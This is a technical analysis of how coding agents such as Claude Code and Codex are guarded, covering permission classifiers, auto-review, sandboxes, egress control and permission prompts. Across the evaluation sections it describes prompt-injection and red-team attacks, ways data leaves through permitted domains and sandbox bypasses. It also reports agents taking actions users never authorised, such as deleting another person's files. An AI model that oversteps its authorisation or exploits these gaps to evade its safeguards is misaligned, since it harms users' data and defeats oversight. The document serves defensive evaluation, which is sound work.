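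These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't correct for the way Anthropic chose the cases, and the 52 overeager actions include only behaviour that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used this collection to tune the quick filter and to decide what the classifier should read, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on a fresh set of actions, which would be a fairer test.

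The classifier has also changed since March. In an August comparison with human reviewers, auto mode missed 11% of a different set of dangerous commands. That rate falls inside the March interval and doesn't establish an improvement.

### What a 0.4% false-positive rate means in a long job

A false-positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long job. If the classifier reviews 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent:

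chance of at least one wrong block = 1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

As with an injection screen, the errors probably cluster in practice, so some jobs would suffer several wrong blocks and many would have none.

The number of denials in real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions each would include a denial even if every action were harmless. Someone would have to read the denials to learn how many were correct.

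### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. To measure convenience on real work, Trębacz and colleagues sampled internal Codex sessions from March 2026 and checked whether the reviewer would accept requests that users had approved. It accepted 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough false-positive rate, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse.

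| Synthetic test | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: remote code execution, secret exfiltration, external upload | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

Adding the deletion and tampering categories lowers the reviewer's injection result from 99.3% to 90.2%, so the reviewer must do much worse on them. If they made up half of all the cases, it would catch about 81% of them. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed such cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the 90.2% figure understates how good the reviewer's judgment is. For leaks, the 99.3% figure is more relevant because it covers both secret exfiltration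 and external upload.

The MonitoringBench figure measures performance on an easier task, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. A long attack therefore gives the reviewer many chances, and the rejection could come after the damage.

Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and Claude Code's classifier caught 83%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI wrote its test cases, while Anthropic collected actions that an agent had actually attempted. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its rate.

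### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Both products miss far more when the user's request doesn't say how far the agent may go. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent stress test of auto mode from April 2026, used 128 prompts for four kinds of routine operations work: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The prompts varied in how clearly they named the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the environment was. Permitted targets sat next to forbidden ones.

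The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). According to the study, this differs from Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used very different work, and the results don't contradict each other.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from the exemption for edits inside the project. The study's raw counts imply that such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier reviewed the other 64 actions and allowed them, a miss rate of 70.3% for the unauthorised actions it reviewed. Sending it every edit would therefore have helped only a little, unless it judged edits much better than commands.

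Auto mode also missed more of the small actions. It let through 94.4% of the unauthorised actions in the prompts with the narrowest reach and 77.6% in those with the widest, so it seems to respond to scale. The benchmark contained no data leaks, but if the same pattern holds for them, auto mode would miss small leaks more often, and one short password can matter more than a large folder.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code. They used reference answers that a program could check, instead of labels assigned by a language model and verified by humans, as in the April study. They then added a sentence to each request stating the request's limits, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

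| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked | Missed with limits stated | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones, so a denial did not indicate that an action was unauthorised. Claude Code's classifier did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In three runs on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

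Most of these misses happened because the rule was never stated. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the classifier approved. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had said so. Once the request included that restriction, the classifier blocked the same deletion.

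The stress tests measure missing information more than poor judgment, because a classifier that hasn't been given the rule can't distinguish the forbidden deletion from the permitted one beside it. Blocking whenever the limits are unclear would be more cautious and would fit Anthropic's instructions, under which whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But it would also block the permitted deletion. Missing information is still a real risk for users, who often leave things out of their requests.

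Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the classifiers. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product with the limits stated, and no agent proposed an unauthorised action in any of the 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A team that writes its own will forget some limits, and nobody has tested how much protection a partial statement gives.

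Stronger classifier models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of Codex's 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 for the default reviewer, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that more powerful models judge both risk and user intent better. Claude Opus 5.5's low miss rate, one in 24, is misleading because the model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, it blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23 with the default model.

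Yang and colleagues also measured how much worse a classifier performs when it can't read tool results. They gave nine models the same instructions and varied the input. When the request included explicit limits, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The miss rate fell most for job cancellations, from 60% to 4%, because the command contains only the job's identifier. When the request didn't include explicit limits, the tool results didn't help. None of them contained hostile text aimed at the classifier, so the experiment measured the drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool results but not the benefit.

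Another weakness is that Codex's reviewer can approve actions it rates as medium-risk even when the user hasn't clearly authorised them. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk, usually because it judged the action to be small or reversible. A leak of private data should count as high-risk if the reviewer recognises it.

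### Attacks designed to get past the classifier

The unauthorised actions in these tests came from agents that were trying to help. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. The three collections it used covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and broader failures.

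Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding checks on repositories and rules on secrets and confidential material. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, so the results on a held-out set that Apollo never shared are more convincing. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12 attacks in 100, the improved one would catch six of those and miss nearly two others, for a total of about eight misses. The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks that Anthropic hadn't studied.

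Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so the precision of the 7% is unknown. It also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But malicious actions are the relevant case for a user whose agent has been hijacked. Apollo's attackers also didn't get another round against the improved classifier, whereas a persistent attacker would.

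### Prompt injection from start to finish

Trajectory Labs tested models and guardrails together in the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the loss of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic had no access to the 72 scenarios.

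| Model | With the classifier | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 attempts | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole but weak evidence for auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts without guardrails. The models ignored nearly every attempt on their own, leaving the injection screen and the classifier almost nothing to stop. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they tested each product on 244 injection cases, because no agent proposed an unauthorised action for its classifier to judge. In those cases, the classifiers still blocked about 12% of authorised actions in Claude Code and 0.7% in Codex.

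The evaluation gives a better measure of Auto-review because more of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks fell from about 137 in Full Access mode to 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. Part of that reduction is due to Codex's sandbox, which Full Access mode also lacks.

The 69% reduction is much smaller than one would expect from the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own injection test. OpenAI's test covered only actions that the reviewer examined, while Trajectory Labs counted every successful attack, including any that needed no review. Many of Trajectory Labs' scenarios also used a browser, where OpenAI's models did worse, and Codex reviews only some calls to outside tools.

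Several features of the evaluation limit the comparison between the two companies:

- Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. All the tested models faced them as unseen attacks, so none of them faced an attacker who had adapted to it.
- Both products used a browser integration that Trajectory Labs had built. It lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the models.
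- OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might do better.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can prove

When a test finds no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 720 attempts, this gives 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%.

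The truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeated runs with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree:

effective number of attempts = 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the 720 attempts provide as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.3%. By the same reasoning, Codex's measured rate is 5.83%, but its true rate could be between 4% and 8% if the runs are independent, or between 2% and 14% if they always agree. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that runs always agree, the ranges for the two products overlap slightly.

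Older results suggest that the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 200 tries, but the success rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. Some attacks apparently kept failing no matter how often the attacker tried. In a constrained coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

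Before the Trajectory Labs results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison. The results support that claim for attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs ran, but the upper bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

### Newer models and attackers who keep trying

Results on the prompt-injection tests in system cards have improved quickly. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of its agent safety tests. According to The Decoder, in a general test by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%.

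The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode turned on. This is weak evidence that the guardrails add to the model's own resistance. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. These figures are no longer the latest, since Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection in agents. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

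Outside researchers have also beaten auto mode. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run hostile code in three of five attempts in the main test, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This shows that the attack can work, but five attempts are too few to estimate how often it does, because three successes in five are consistent with any true rate from about 15% to 95%.

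The result is consistent with the zero in Trajectory Labs' evaluation because the model had not obeyed planted instructions, as Willison (2026) acknowledged in a correction in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The danger came from the files around the model, much as in Willison's earlier example of the malicious helper program. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but the classifier blocked the attempt, a false positive that does far more harm than one that only forces a retry.

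According to Crosley, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort protection and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with egress control.

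## Sandboxes and limits on network access

Permission rules and the action classifier check a command before it starts, so they can miss an upload hidden in a test script that the command runs. A sandbox with egress control blocks the upload when the script attempts it, unless the sandbox permits the destination.

### How a sandbox confines a command

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, its limits apply to each shell command the agent runs and to any programs that command starts. If a test runner starts a script and the script starts a download program, all three have the same limits. A command deny rule would check only the text of the command that started the test runner.

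By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the working directory and a temporary folder. It can read almost everything on the computer, including login keys in the user's home folder, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Users have to list the files they want to protect.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the real network, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks almost every connection except one to a proxy. The proxy is a small program that runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox, and forwards traffic. It compares the host name of each requested connection with lists of allowed and denied domains. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect, even to an allowed host.

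In the planted setup guide example, a sandboxed command could read the .env file but couldn't post it to the stranger's server, because the list of allowed domains starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code would prompt the developer to allow or deny the new host, and approval would last for the rest of the session. A stricter setting blocks unlisted hosts without prompting.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

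Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 post that introduced the sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits work only in combination. If a team restricts files but leaves the network open, a hijacked agent can send out anything it can still read. With only the network restricted, the agent can change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, such as the terminal's startup script. That program has full network access, so the agent can use it to get around the network limit.

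For this reason the sandbox also blocks writes to certain files inside the working directory, including Claude Code's settings, the folders that hold its hooks, and the part of the .git folder where a project can store scripts that run automatically. According to OpenAI, Codex makes the whole .git folder and its own configuration folder read-only.

A later change to the settings can undo the protection. Anthropic advises users who give commands write access to another folder to check that this doesn't cancel a network restriction, and users who allow another domain to check that this doesn't cancel a file restriction. Claude Code's defaults restrict writing files much more than reading them, so they rely more on the network limit than on the file limit to prevent leaks. A team should therefore block commands from reading login keys and other credentials before it allows any host where strangers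 can receive data.

### Isolating the shell, the whole agent or a cloud machine

A team can put the sandbox around only the shell commands, the whole agent on a developer's computer, or a machine in the cloud.

| Arrangement | What it confines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | Shell commands and their child processes | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks and mods |
| Container or virtual machine | The whole Claude Code process, including its tools and hooks | Services that run elsewhere, such as remote MCP servers |
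| Cloud session | Commands and file edits, on a machine that Anthropic manages | GitHub and connector traffic, which uses separate routes |

The shell sandbox is the easiest to set up, but it restricts only shell commands. Claude Code reads files and fetches web pages with separate tools, Read and WebFetch, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from commands doesn't hide it from Read, and the list of allowed domains doesn't limit WebFetch. Permission rules govern those tools. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

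Other products have the same gap. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot agent covers processes started through the shell tool but not MCP servers or setup steps. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists connectors, MCP servers and browser use among the features that have their own controls outside Codex's command sandbox.

A team can isolate all of Claude Code by running it inside a container, which has its own files and network rules but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it has its own kernel. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a lighter option, a separate program that applies the shell sandbox's limits to the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs, even in auto mode.

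An outer boundary, such as a container, doesn't protect the data a team puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials. The container usually also holds the project's code, since the agent has to work on it.

A cloud session starts on a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository. The clone doesn't include files that exist only on the developer's laptop, so if the developer never committed the .env file, the agent can't leak it from there. Tests that need a password from that file will fail until someone supplies it another way. By default, the session can reach package registries and a list of other common development sites.

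Anthropic has had to balance strict isolation against reliability in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In the original design, the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside the sandbox that decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get a command past them. But Cowork became unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside. The code the agent runs stays inside, where the machine's file and network limits still apply.

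Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies often run security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring.

### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or a company turns it on.

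| On a developer's computer | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off |
| Network access for shell commands | None | No sandbox limit; with the sandbox on, no domains allowed in advance |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders | Wherever the user can; with the sandbox on, the working directory and a temporary folder |
| Native Windows | Has a sandbox | Has no sandbox |

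*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, is consistent with this comparison. It describes Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in and Codex's as the most serious sandboxing effort among the eleven.

The difference matters most when a harmless-looking command does something harmful. If the agent openly proposes to upload the .env file, Claude Code's classifier reviews the request first by default, and in Codex the agent has to ask the user for network access, or Auto-review if the user has turned it on. But if a routine test run contains a hidden upload, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection even if nobody notices the upload. In Claude Code's default configuration, nothing stops the upload once the classifier or a permission rule has allowed the tests.

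Users can weaken either product's protection with a single setting. Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access to the internet, unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that enforces domain rules. In Claude Code, the user allows network access one domain at a time, but by default the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user or the classifier normally reviews the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command approves it without a prompt. A rule written to let tests run without a prompt can therefore also let them run outside the sandbox.

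Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing. A company that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start in that case and can forbid retries outside the sandbox. On macOS, Codex doesn't run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

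An agent can't leak a password that never enters its environment. Withholding the password works even against attempts to take it that nobody foresaw, which a guard around the password could miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) points out that this protection is the same against a careless user, an overeager model and an attacker.

The difficulty is that agents need credentials to do useful work, such as pushing a finished branch to GitHub. Claude Code's cloud sessions solve this with a proxy outside the virtual machine:

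1. The git program inside the machine identifies itself with a limited credential made for the session.
2. The proxy checks this credential and the request.
3. The proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The agent can push code without holding the real token. If a hijacked agent sent out everything it could read, the attacker would get only the session's limited credential.

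The proxy also restricts what the agent can do on GitHub. According to Anthropic, it serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it refuses to delete branches. The October 2025 post described a check that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch, but the current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and advises teams to set branch protection rules on GitHub.

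Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for other services. A user can store an API key as a "network secret" and list the hosts that should receive it. A proxy adds the key to requests to those hosts after the requests leave the machine. Ordinary environment variables don't have this protection, because any command in the session can read them. Adding a network secret also lets the session reach the listed hosts, even if its network settings would otherwise block them, which can create a new route out for other data.

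On a developer's own computer, Claude Code can mask a credential by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder, which a local proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Masking works for the keys of many web services but is less useful for a database password, because most database drivers don't use the proxy and so can't connect from inside the sandbox.

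OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives the same advice to companies that build their own agents. It recommends a broker that adds credentials to approved requests, and warns that a secret copied from a secure store into the agent's environment is still exposed to the code the agent runs. In Codex's cloud environments, secrets are available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. Removing the secrets is simpler than using a broker, but it doesn't help when the agent needs them for its task.

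Withholding a credential from an agent protects the credential but not the data it gives access to. An agent that can push through the git proxy can still push confidential text to a public repository attached to the session. A team also cannot withhold the source code that the agent is supposed to edit, so it needs to limit where the agent can send that code.

### What held and what failed at Anthropic

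Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable. They include the virtual machine software; seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the Linux kernel; and gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the kernel. The failures came from software Anthropic wrote around these tools, the order of Claude Code's startup steps, and a user who was deceived.

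Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code was reading the project's settings during startup, before asking for that agreement. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. A shell sandbox would not have been a reliable defence in these cases, because hooks run outside it.

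Claude Cowork leaked data through a destination that its allow-list permitted. Cowork needs access to Anthropic's own API, and an outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Cowork upload a user's files through that API to an attacker's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", Anthropic writes. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only whether the destination was permitted.

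Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain allows everything that can be done through it, so it changed the proxy. The proxy now reads requests to the API and passes only those that carry the session's own token, which prevents the agent from using someone else's account. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't determine whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's program.

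Harmful instructions can also come from the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send cloud credentials outside the company. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often agents comply with such requests in general.

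An injection screen would not have examined the instructions, because they didn't arrive in a tool result. Anthropic also argues that a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes has nothing unusual to detect when the user asked for the action. A hard deny rule addresses this problem in principle, because no request can waive it. The exercise took place before Anthropic introduced the hard-deny setting, so it doesn't show how well the rule would have worked.

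Anthropic considers controls on the environment the only defence that works in this situation. Egress control would have blocked the transfer, and a file limit could have kept the credentials out of reach. However, Claude Code's default file limits let sandboxed commands read such credentials, and a sandbox that asks the user to approve each new host would have asked the employee who had just been deceived. A company-controlled list of allowed hosts that the employee can't extend would avoid this approval weakness.

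The proxy can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two flaws that let traffic get past the network sandbox. A deterministic rule can fail if the program that enforces it has a bug, which supports Anthropic's advice to prefer widely tested components to custom ones.

### Permitted destinations can still carry data out

A host allow-list restricts where an agent can send data, but not what data it sends. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to allow exfiltration. Public and private repositories share that host name, so the sandbox can't distinguish between them and the action classifier has to.

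Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic it forwards. It relies on the host name that the program supplies, so a program that disguises its real destination could reach a host that isn't on the list. A company can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic, but the company must then handle all filtering itself, because Claude Code's domain rules no longer apply to traffic sent through the replacement.

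Operators can also restrict the types of request an agent may send to permitted sites. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its guide to internet access for Codex in the cloud, recommends allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads but not every leak, because even a request to fetch a page sends the page's address, which can contain data. The guide also offers a ready-made list of common development sites, which is convenient but includes github.com and gitlab.com, where anyone can open an account.

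Researchers are trying to base the decision to allow a network request on the data being sent as well as the destination. *Flowsh* (2026) describes an experimental shell for agents with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. The shell runs each command in a bubblewrap sandbox and sends all external traffic through a proxy that can read it. In principle, such a system could let an agent send public documentation to a site but block it from sending the contents of a private file there.

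An agent whose commands have no network access still communicates with the company that runs its model. Anthropic warns that in a cloud session with the network disabled, Claude Code can still reach the Anthropic API, which may allow data to leave the machine. Files the agent reads also go to the model provider as part of the prompt, with or without a sandbox. A company that doesn't trust the provider with certain files has to prevent the agent from reading them.

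### The work of maintaining the limits

Each new tool or service may require a change to the sandbox. A package manager needs its registry, a deployment tool may need to write outside the project, and a test suite may need a database. The list of permitted hosts can become long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents under strict security limits, allows access only to a fixed list of 205 domains.

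Some programs don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox even after a user allows the right host. They include Docker, which runs containers, and many tools that open their own network connections. A user can exclude such a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. If it runs a script in the working directory, the agent may be able to edit that script first, so one exception can remove much of the protection.

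These difficulties encourage people to allow more than they need. A developer whose build fails repeatedly may permit every subdomain of a site, or turn the sandbox off. To check that the limits still hold after such changes, a team could use a method from *Permission Denied*. Before each run, the benchmark attempts the forbidden operations, tries several ways around the restrictions, and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, it discards the environment and starts again.

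A working sandbox interrupts developers less because Claude Code can run a command without asking if the command can't reach anything outside the agreed limits. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevented, and a team whose work needs many outside services would probably see a smaller reduction.

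### The classifier approves hosts and the sandbox enforces them

Claude Code can combine the classifier with the sandbox. The sandbox can control a command's network connections after it starts, which the classifier can't do, but it can't determine which connections the task needs. The classifier can assess whether the task needs a particular host. When a user turns on both auto mode and the sandbox, the agent attaches a list of required hosts to each command that needs any beyond the usual allow-list.

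Suppose the agent wants to install the project's packages from the npm registry:

1. The agent proposes the installation command and names registry.npmjs.org as the host it needs.
2. The classifier reviews the command and the host together. An allow rule can't approve the command in its place.
3. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens that host for this one command, for as long as it runs.
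4. If the command tries to contact any other host that isn't already on the allow-list, the sandbox refuses the connection and reports the host's name to the agent.

The approval doesn't carry over to the next command, which must list its own hosts. But in Manual mode, a host that the user approves stays open for the rest of the session, so unrelated commands can also use it.

This design helps protect against malicious code that the classifier can't detect because the code never appears in its input. Willison's example is a malicious helper program for downloading model files. If the agent had declared only the site that hosts the files, the sandbox would stop the helper from sending data to an unrelated server. The classifier would only have to determine that downloading the files required that site, not that the helper was malicious.

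After a refusal, however, the agent can run the command again with the missing host added. Legitimate installations often need this because packages may download files from hosts the agent didn't expect. A hijacked agent, or one determined to finish the job, could request access to an attacker's server in the same way. The sandbox depends on the classifier to reject that request, and the classifier can make the same mistakes about hosts as about other actions.

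The agent can also use a wildcard to request access to all subdomains of a domain, which gives a malicious program more possible destinations. Once the classifier has approved a host, the sandbox allows any data to be sent there, including data unrelated to the command's purpose.

Companies can set outer limits on these approvals. A domain on the deny-list stays blocked even if the classifier approves it. If a company locks the allow-list, Claude Code rejects per-command lists, and the agent can reach only hosts the company has permitted in advance. This is less flexible than the combined design, but classifier errors cannot widen the agent's access. Locking the list suits repositories whose code is especially sensitive and whose dependencies rarely change.

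## Permission prompts, allow rules and least privilege

Claude Code originally relied on the developer to catch dangerous actions. The agent could read files freely but needed approval to edit a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and already install software from strangers several times a week. But within weeks, users developed approval fatigue and began approving prompts without reading them closely.

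### What users do with prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97 prompts in 100 were for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for larger pieces of work. This contrast is stronger evidence that they review prompts carelessly, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it because they dislike the design, not because it looks dangerous.

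Many users write allow rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which in practice also lets the agent run any code. It doesn't say whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users whose rules allow any code is between 24% and 48%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which skips the prompts.

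Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI. A sizable minority of Codex users there allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file had a rule that always allowed a command to start a second Codex agent with its checks turned off. A developer with rules this broad might never see a permission prompt for the upload in the .env example.

### Why attention fades

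Reviewing permission prompts is tedious because almost all of them are harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

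Even an attentive user may learn little from a permission prompt, because it usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file incidents involving agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision in 31. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script may be only two words long, but approving it approves all the code in the script.

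Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent and stopping it when it makes mistakes can help a long task succeed, but it is a poor defence against leaks because the data may have been sent out before anyone reacts.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

To compare people with the action classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

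Anthropic reports that testers stopped 143 of the commands and auto mode stopped 937. They overlapped on 137 commands, while auto mode alone stopped 800 and testers alone stopped 6.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. If each command had needed approval from both, the number stopped would have been:

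143 + 937 − 137 = 943

943 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

Adding a tester to auto mode would therefore have gained only 0.6 percentage points. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where the classifier most needed help. The commands that fooled the classifier may have looked less alarming to people too. The calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with auto mode on, but they would have seen far fewer prompts and might have read them more closely.

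Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

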